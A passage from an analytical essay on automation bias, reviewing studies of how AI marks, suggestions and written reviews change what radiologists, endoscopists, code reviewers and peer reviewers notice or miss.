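The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the comparison only after seeing the first results. The readers with the software also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, and they recalled slightly fewer healthy women. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance made them do nine points worse on every kind of cancer, the missing marks would explain about 16 points of the 25-point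 gap on unmarked cancers.

The readers' earlier practice may have contributed to the misses. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had included one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so an unmarked mammogram was usually a healthy one. In the new set, a third of the unmarked mammograms came from women with cancer, and nobody told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful. The readers seem to have kept relying on what they had learned about the software when it no longer applied. Tool fluency could plausibly have this effect, but the study had no comparison group of readers who were new to the software.

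Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or may see something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. Only in the first case has the reader's attention narrowed. Readers in the study were instructed to look at the films before the marks, but they recorded only one decision, with the marks in front of them.

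The same researchers later returned to the original trial to find out whether its average of no effect concealed anything. In Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, they measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They scored each reader's unaided skill as

sensitivity + specificity − 1

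On this measure, a perfect reader scores 1 and one who can't tell cancers from healthy cases scores 0. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct decisions. The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers, or about 13 fewer correct decisions. Both changes are easy to overlook among the 3,000 decisions that the readers made about cancers with the software.

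The loss among the best readers is less certain. The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and six readers is a small sample. People who score best on one occasion also tend to do a little worse on the next, because some of them were lucky. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, since a reader's skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers they recalled.

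There is stronger evidence that the software had trouble with the same cancers that people did. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so most of its correct marks were on cancers that nearly everyone would have found without it.

### Where readers look

Eye-tracking can help determine whether people look at the places detection software leaves unmarked. Drew and colleagues used it in older laboratory work to study how much of an image people search when the software's marks are visible. *The message matters* cites their work as evidence that people miss more unmarked targets with the software than without it.

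Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked where 12 radiologists looked as they each read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The areas around the points where their eyes rested covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with it. With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the area around a cancer (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 without it) but took about the same time over each case.

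With AI support, the radiologists' attention narrowed and their accuracy improved. The chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one rose from 93% to 97%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is reasonable when the AI marks the right places. But these figures are averages over all cancers, so they don't show how often radiologists found the ones the AI missed.

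Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how well readers detect cancers that AI misses. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The cases included 40 cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

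The readers also made slightly fewer fixations on the cancers that the AI had missed, 0.44 per second with it and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation every half minute. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too*, uses the eye-tracking to explain the missed cancers and writes that the search "itself contracted". Such a small change seems unlikely to explain so many misses, unless the readers skipped the exact spot where the cancer was. It seems more likely that they often saw something and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

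The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. A false mark should make a recall more likely, but this AI also displayed a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one healthy mammogram, it marked three places with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The AI session always came second, so some of the change could have happened without AI.

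### Wrong advice at three levels of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether experience protects radiologists from bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

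| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Moderate experience hardly reduced the gap. The very experienced group's gap was about two-fifths smaller than the inexperienced group's, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either other group.

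These gaps compare good advice with bad advice, and without unaided readings we can't tell how much of each gap is harm from the bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. A suggested category is also more like an anchor than a mark on an image is, so following it doesn't show that a radiologist looked less carefully.

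*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. This pattern is consistent with domain expertise protecting readers, but each group made only 30 of these ratings per condition.

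Readers may find it easier to reject a false mark than to notice a missing one. With a false mark, they can check a specific place and use their knowledge of blood vessels to see that nothing is wrong, but when a mark is missing, nothing prompts them to use that knowledge. This could explain why very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm marks, while screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience missed so many of the cancers that the AI had missed.

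It could also explain why the most skilled readers in the ImageChecker trial seemed to lose the most. Without the software, they caught 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so they had more correct decisions to lose.

All of these comparisons concern experience with medical images, not practice with AI, so they say little about tool fluency.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

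In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous. A common measure of quality is therefore the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when doctors who regularly use such a system have to work without it.

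Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether the system was on or off. Doctors who used the AI on some days therefore did many examinations without it on others. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

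Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four centres.

Three months is a short time to lose an ability practised for decades, though many people have understood this result as experts losing their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who often use AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Doctors may also have adopted a way of looking that works when the system draws attention to polyps, and kept using it when the system was off. The chess players likewise stayed slow to find the shorter win after the longer one was gone. Such a habit could be a real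 effect of tool fluency, and doctors could presumably unlearn it faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

There are also reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

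The results with AI increase this doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. According to a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raises detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. If it helped these doctors, something else must have lowered their results, possibly a loss of vigilance or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit.

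The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change was small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the centres with the highest initial rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

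A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
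|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate once the AI was removed did not differ significantly from their rate before it. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly either, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 24% reduction in their odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. A loss that large seems unlikely here, although this study counted polyps rather than adenomas.

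The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the loss. Doctors who work with AI on some days and without it on others would be the right people to study, and researchers could randomly assign some of them to work entirely without it.

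### More cancers found in a real screening programme

Laboratory experiments on missed cancers include far more AI errors than ordinary practice does. The Swedish MASAI trial tested readers and AI together in a working breast screening programme, where few women have cancer and the AI is usually right. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI.

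In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them. Only mammograms with the highest score, 10 out of 10, went to two radiologists.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, without a significant rise in false positives. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

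But finding more cancers doesn't show that readers missed fewer, because a more sensitive method can also find slow-growing tumours that would have caused no trouble for years. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

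| Per 100,000 women | Two readers, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 500 | 640 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes the reduction to AI. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, and epocrates gives specificity as 98.5% in both groups.

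This is the strongest evidence in favour of detection software, because it comes from ordinary patients and counts the cancers that screening missed. But for most women it compares one radiologist and an AI with two radiologists, so it doesn't show how the software's marks changed what an individual radiologist noticed.

### How totals can rise while readers miss more unflagged cancers

The trial and the laboratory experiments may both be right, because the total depends on how often the AI flags a cancer. Let *f* be the share of cancers that it flags, *g* the percentage points by which readers improve on those, and *h* the points they lose on the rest. The overall change in sensitivity is then

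*f* × *g* − (1 − *f*) × *h*

Suppose readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI doesn't flag, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The AI there flagged 26 of 40 cancers, or 65%, so readers would have to gain more than 17 points on the flagged cancers to detect more cancers overall. If an AI flags 90% of cancers, a gain of 4 points is enough. Readers could therefore react to a missing mark in the same way in both cases, yet detect fewer cancers overall with the first AI and more with the second.

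A rough calculation shows how large a loss the Swedish results could conceal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined the version of the AI that MASAI used, on Norwegian screening data. That version gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that readers found at screening and to 45% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied in Sweden, about 65 of the 500 cancers found without AI would lack the highest score, as would 97 of the 176 interval cancers. Readers missed those 97 without AI, so using AI could only have led them to miss some of the 65.

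Suppose AI made readers miss 45% of those 65, a loss in proportion to the one Taib and colleagues measured. They would miss about 29 cancers per 100,000 women, far fewer than the AI-supported group's overall gain of 140. If all 29 became interval cancers, the total would still fall to 155 as long as readers found 50 of the 79 interval cancers with the highest score. Finding 50 would be a very good result, because in the review of 46 interval cancers, an AI marked the correct place in only 35%, which would be about 62 of the 176. A loss as large as the one in the laboratory is therefore just about compatible with the trial, and a loss half that size would be easier to reconcile with it. Some of the missed cancers might also grow too slowly to appear within two years.

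None of this shows that the Swedish radiologists missed more unflagged cancers. If they did, narrowed attention may not be the reason. Mammograms below the highest score had one reader instead of two, and one reader will miss some cancers that a second would have caught, even if the first is as attentive as ever.

Researchers could find out by running the AI on the mammograms of the women who had standard screening and comparing how many interval cancers it left unflagged in each group. To separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of having one fewer reader, they would need a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI. Comparing each radiologist's first months with the AI to their later ones would also help show whether practice made the misses more or less common.

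## Controlled experiments with reviewers who start from an AI's review

A language model, unlike detection software for mammograms, can write a whole review with a reason for each complaint, and a human reviewer can submit most of it unchanged. Experiments on reviewers who start from an AI's review are newer than the medical studies, and most are smaller. In two of them, researchers planted faults or false scores, so they could count some of the errors people missed.

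### Three ways to review the same programs

Tufano and colleagues recruited 29 developers for their code review experiment, all but one of whom worked as professional developers at the time. They had an average of 11.4 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers planted 48 faults across the 12 programs, avoiding very obvious ones such as mistakes that crash the program. Most of the faults made the code harder to understand or change, and the rest made it behave wrongly. For example, a function that should have converted numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8.

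The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one without help and two with a review supposedly written by an AI. GPT-4 did write one of these reviews, in response to a one-sentence prompt. To imitate a future tool that catches everything, the researchers wrote the other themselves, listing every seeded fault, and had ChatGPT rephrase it. The developers could delete or reword the comments they received and add their own.

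Only 18 of the 29 developers contributed all three reviews. The researchers selected 72 reviews, 24 from each condition, so that every condition included the same programs equally often.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list of seeded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
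| Seeded faults found | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines the whole group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the seeded faults after 56 minutes of work, the same percentage as reviewers without it. GPT-4's review already covered 42% of the faults on average, so submitting it without reading it would have produced nearly the same result.

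The experiment was too small to show that the AI's review made no difference. The researchers' estimates imply a 95% confidence interval from half to twice an unaided reviewer's odds of finding a fault. For a fault that half of unaided reviewers would find, that means a detection rate between 33% and 66%. The differences in time and confidence were also small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-4's review made the final reviews longer, mostly by adding less serious complaints. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The seeded faults averaged 2.2, other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's issues was a suggestion to add comments explaining a method's logic, which it had described as sound. GPT-4 also missed serious faults, including the hexadecimal one. The two developers' ratings agreed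 only modestly, so the small gap between 1.8 and 1.6 may not mean much.

### The same coverage each, but less as a group

Reviewers with and without AI help each commented on a similar number of lines. As a group, though, those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the unaided group's 484. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues from three reviewers who had GPT-4's review.

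The narrowing would therefore be visible only when comparing different people's reviews, as in the hypothetical example of three people who share a tool.

The size of this effect is uncertain because Tufano and colleagues didn't report a statistical test for the group totals. Reviewers also chose how much code to attach to each comment, so one unaided reviewer who selected whole functions could have added dozens of lines to the total without looking at more of the program than anyone else.

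GPT-4's review also drew attention to new places. Nobody in the other two conditions commented on 181 of the 371 lines. A team could therefore cover more if some members start from the AI's review than if all or none do.

Lower coverage isn't always bad, either. The group with the complete list commented on 407 lines, also fewer than the unaided group, partly because nearly everyone reported the same seeded faults. These were the most serious problems in the programs, so we want reviewers to agree on them. In the GPT-4 group, much of the overlap between reviewers consisted of minor complaints.

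### What reviewers added to the AI's list

Reviewers given an AI's list still looked for other problems. Those with the complete list kept all four of its issues on average and added 5.6 of their own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were seeded faults and about 5.7 were not. The complete list therefore didn't reduce the number of other problems that reviewers found.

Reviewers with GPT-4's list added 4.7 issues, while unaided reviewers reported 7.7. GPT-4 had already listed some problems that people would have found themselves, so the difference doesn't measure how much less they searched.

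A better test is how many seeded faults the reviewers found that GPT-4 had missed. Tufano and colleagues report only the total share of seeded faults that reviewers found, 50%, but we can roughly estimate the lower end of the range. GPT-4's list included 42% of the seeded faults. If reviewers kept all of these, they found another 8% themselves, which is about 14% of the faults GPT-4 missed.

If unaided reviewers found 80% of the faults on GPT-4's list, they must also have found about 28% of the faults not on it to reach 50% overall. That is twice as many as the reviewers with the list found. But if the reviewers with the list deleted a fifth of its correct comments, they too would have found 28% of the faults not on it, and the list would not have reduced how many other faults they found.

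Reviewers with the complete list kept practically all of it, which suggests that people rarely delete correct comments. A loss on the faults GPT-4 missed therefore seems more likely than no loss. Tufano and colleagues also think that GPT-4's review biased reviewers, who found hardly any seeded faults beyond those it contained. However, this calculation uses a median in place of an average, and with so few reviews the true figures could be quite different. The researchers have published their data, so it should be possible to calculate separate detection rates for the faults GPT-4 listed and those it missed.

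GPT-4's list may have caused a loss when the complete list apparently didn't because it took more effort to check. It was about twice as long and contained some complaints that reviewers rejected. The complete list also included every seeded fault, so it can't show whether reviewers would have overlooked serious problems that it didn't mention.

Comments from other people can also direct reviewers' attention. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code, some of them after seeing existing review comments. The comments helped those participants find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 participants, Fregnan and colleagues changed only the order of the files, and reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. Some of the AI review's influence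 may therefore come from showing reviewers anything before they start.

### Experience in the code review experiment

Years of programming experience made no detectable difference to how many seeded faults reviewers found. The statistical model's estimates for the effect of ten more years ranged from reducing the odds of finding a fault by almost half to raising them by about 30%. Developers' confidence in their reviews was about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale for each additional decade of experience.

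The researchers didn't test whether an AI's list affected experienced reviewers less. Any seasoned developer could also understand the programs without special knowledge. Experience might matter more in reviewing a banking system, where a reviewer has to know what the code is supposed to do.

The experiment also did not test tool fluency. Tufano and colleagues say participants' lack of practice with automated code review may have influenced the results, because people without that practice may not know how far to trust the comments. They recommend longer studies that give developers time to form an opinion of the tool.

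### What better AI reviewers change

This experiment used a version of GPT-4 that is now outdated, so we can learn little about current models from its finding that an AI review adds mainly minor issues. Current models write much better reviews, at least of scientific papers. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which former journal editors and an AI judge compared reviews of unpublished papers. Both preferred the AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases.

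EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) names Claude as the reviewer and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The papers' own authors also rated most of the human reports highly. These results concern how useful the feedback seemed, and a useful review can still miss serious faults. The editors' preference is stronger evidence than the AI judge's, because an AI may favour text that resembles its own.

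The complete list now seems a better guide than GPT-4's list to the effect of a good AI reviewer. Reviewers given the complete list reported nearly all the seeded faults and still found other problems, a large improvement on unaided review. They spent no less time, though, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. A real tool would also occasionally miss a fault, and people may have less reason to look for missed faults as the tool's lists improve. None of the reviewers in this experiment had spent months using a list that was nearly always right.

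### Teaching experts and planted scores

In Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), *EduPanel*, twelve people with teaching experience each scored twelve teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, including factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. They recorded their own scores first (unaided-first review). They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated how much they agreed with them, and could change their own score.

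The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors. They excluded unsuitable cases, such as those on which the experts had no clear consensus, which left 26 planted errors to analyse.

The experts clearly disagreed with the AI (rating their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5) in 44% of their judgments of planted errors and 10% of their judgments of correct scores. Larger errors were easier to detect, but the experts objected only 55% of the time even when the error was four points, the full range of the scale. They noticed undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

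These rates make the experts look easier to mislead than they were. They left 79% of their own scores on the planted errors unchanged, so the false scores changed at most 21%. An expert who already has a score can ignore a wrong one without objecting to it. Reviewers usually see the AI's score first, so they have no earlier judgment to keep, and we can't tell from this experiment how often false scores would mislead them.

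As with false marks on scans, the experts knew exactly what to check, so the detection rates don't show how well they would notice an omission.

Seeing the AI's judgment made the experts agree more with one another on the scores that the researchers hadn't altered. Their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so those scores may have favoured experts who moved towards the AI. When Dong and colleagues calculated the reference scores from the experts' first ratings alone, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

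The study had no comparison group that scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's judgment, so some of the improvement and added agreement may come from thinking about the videos a second time.

The pattern of the changes is also unusual. On 80 aspects where the AI was right, the experts changed 17% of their 960 scores, or about 163. All these changes fell on about 15 of the aspects (19%). Twelve experts can change at most 180 scores on 15 aspects, so nearly all of them must have changed their scores on the same few. This would be surprising if they had worked independently, but Dong and colleagues mention a discussion among the experts, which might explain it.

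Experts who move towards the same AI's scores can also adopt its errors. On average, this AI scored aspects that required looking at the picture 0.67 points above the reference, compared with 0.24 for the rest. Experts who followed it on those aspects would agree more with one another, but their scores would all be too high. The difference between the two kinds of aspect almost disappeared when the researchers used a GPT model instead of Gemini, so a panel whose members use different models might avoid this particular error.

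The AI also identified an error that all twelve experts had missed. A video on meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases in which the AI may have identified something the experts overlooked. The participants were experienced in teaching, but not necessarily in biology, and the AI was most useful in this study where they lacked domain expertise.

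### Explanations and rejected innovations

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, worked with MIT Solve, which funds start-ups with a social purpose. The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 proposals it had received for making health care more equitable. They recruited 72 experts and 156 non-experts, mostly business students, to decide which proposals deserved a full evaluation.

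Each screener worked under two of three conditions, which researchers assigned at random: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation to accept or reject, or that recommendation with an explanation. An on-screen timer counted down 2.5 minutes for each proposal.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners who agreed without seeing it | Agreed after seeing it alone | Agreed after seeing it with an explanation |
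|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Accept | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The AI's recommendation alone, without an explanation, accounted for most of the change. On criteria that depend on opinion, such as whether a proposal was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Explanations made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed.

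Screeners were also 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had the AI's help, because the AI was strict. The researchers had set its threshold to match the organisers' aim of rejecting more than half of the proposals, and it recommended rejecting 28 of the 48.

This matters for groups because MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently, and they discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends rejecting a good proposal, and screeners follow that advice as often as any other recommendation to reject. Two screeners who hadn't seen the advice would both reject the proposal about 14% of the time (0.38 × 0.38). If both had seen the advice with an explanation, they would both reject the proposal, without discussing it, about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). These figures are rough because people might resist bad advice more often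 than good advice.

Agreeing with the AI more often isn't a mistake if the AI is right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) later analyzed 3,002 decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They report that reviewers who had AI help, with or without explanations, made better decisions than those who had none. Explanations made reviewers follow the AI more but didn't improve their decisions further. There were also signs that explanations might lead reviewers to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals.

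The newest version of the study is less favourable to explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with explanations did not. Screeners who saw explanations rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have accepted. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which early ideas will succeed, but it doesn't depend on how convincing the screeners found the AI.

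A good explanation could help someone check a recommendation, but people may also read it instead of checking. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) note that people generally find AI's narrative explanations understandable, trustworthy and convincing. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that explanations drew people's eyes away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, although they accepted about as much of the AI's advice as before.

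Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and non-experts. This is evidence against the idea that domain expertise protects people, but they defined experts broadly, to include MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and sponsors, who knew the organisation but may have known little about health care. The 2.5-minute timer also gave them little chance to use what they did know.

The study also distinguishes domain expertise from expertise in interacting with AI. When the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI had explained its recommendation. Lane and colleagues take this as early evidence that people skilled at working with AI examine its advice more critically. But clicks are a poor measure of skill or practice. The researchers acknowledge that someone who already disagrees with the AI may click more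 to look for reasons. A fluent user may also need fewer clicks to find the same information.

### One paper and one shared critique

A small pilot from October 2026 illustrates how a shared AI critique might make peer reviewers' scores converge. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Its original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 then wrote a critique without a score, and four newly recruited researchers rated the paper with that critique in front of them. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, which are adjacent options on the conference's scale.

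The pilot proves little about AI assistance. Wang and colleagues chose this paper partly because its original reviewers had disagreed so much. Four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a shared critique. The new reviewers were also different people, and no comparable group rated the paper unaided. The original scores came after the paper's authors had replied to the reviews, but the new reviewers saw no reply.

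Only two of the four new reviewers opened the paper. The other two judged it entirely from the AI's critique, so they couldn't notice any problem the critique left out. They could hardly have disagreed about the paper as much as people who had read it, even if the critique hadn't biased them. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought it made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

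Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the reviewers near the borderline. That is possible, but the critique didn't lead to one obvious score, since ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when it rated it from its own critique.

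## AI assistance in working peer review and code review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of AI in real peer review at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. The AI commented on reviews that reviewers had already written, rather than giving them a critique to start from.

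### Comments on finished reviews

ICLR received 44,831 reviews, and the researchers randomly selected about half of them for AI feedback. An hour after a selected reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 compared it with the paper and sent the reviewer private suggestions, usually three or four. Reviewers could ignore them.

The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3. Such corrections were rare because the system had to quote the passage that showed the reviewer's mistake. Most suggestions were to add more detail.

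Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The first figure leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because they were already well written. Even if nobody revised those, the rate including them would still be 22%.

| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in review length | +21 words | +7 words |
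| Changed a score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer | 116 words | 110 words |
| Changed a score after the authors replied | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The discussions became slightly longer, but average scores didn't change detectably, and chance could explain the difference in acceptance. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews, all from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, and preferred the revised review in 89. Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes this as an improvement in 89% of cases, but most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing.

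None of these figures shows whether reviewers noticed more or fewer faults. The reviewers had finished reading before the feedback arrived, so it could hardly have narrowed their attention. In contrast, people in the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues saw the AI's list first.

Researchers could still use the trial to study whether reviewers converge. A third of the papers had all their reviews selected for feedback and another third had none, so researchers could compare how often reviewers of the same paper made the same criticisms between the two groups.

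*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. Of the survey respondents, 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so reviewers who engaged with the feedback were probably more likely to respond. Those who revised mostly added explanations or clarified their wording. One wrote that they had made "some language changes, but not my decisions".

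Several interviewees found the suggestions too general. Others didn't want to reopen finished work, and one complained that the AI was "like a critic". Chen and colleagues note that sending feedback after the review preserved reviewers' independence but made them less likely to use the feedback.

More experienced reviewers revised less often. They may have trusted their own judgment more, or their reviews may have needed less work. The researchers also tested several other characteristics, so one result of this strength could easily be due to chance. They found no relationship between how often people used AI tools and whether they considered revising, but a sample of 51 could miss a moderate one.

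### What AI reviewers found in Nature-family papers

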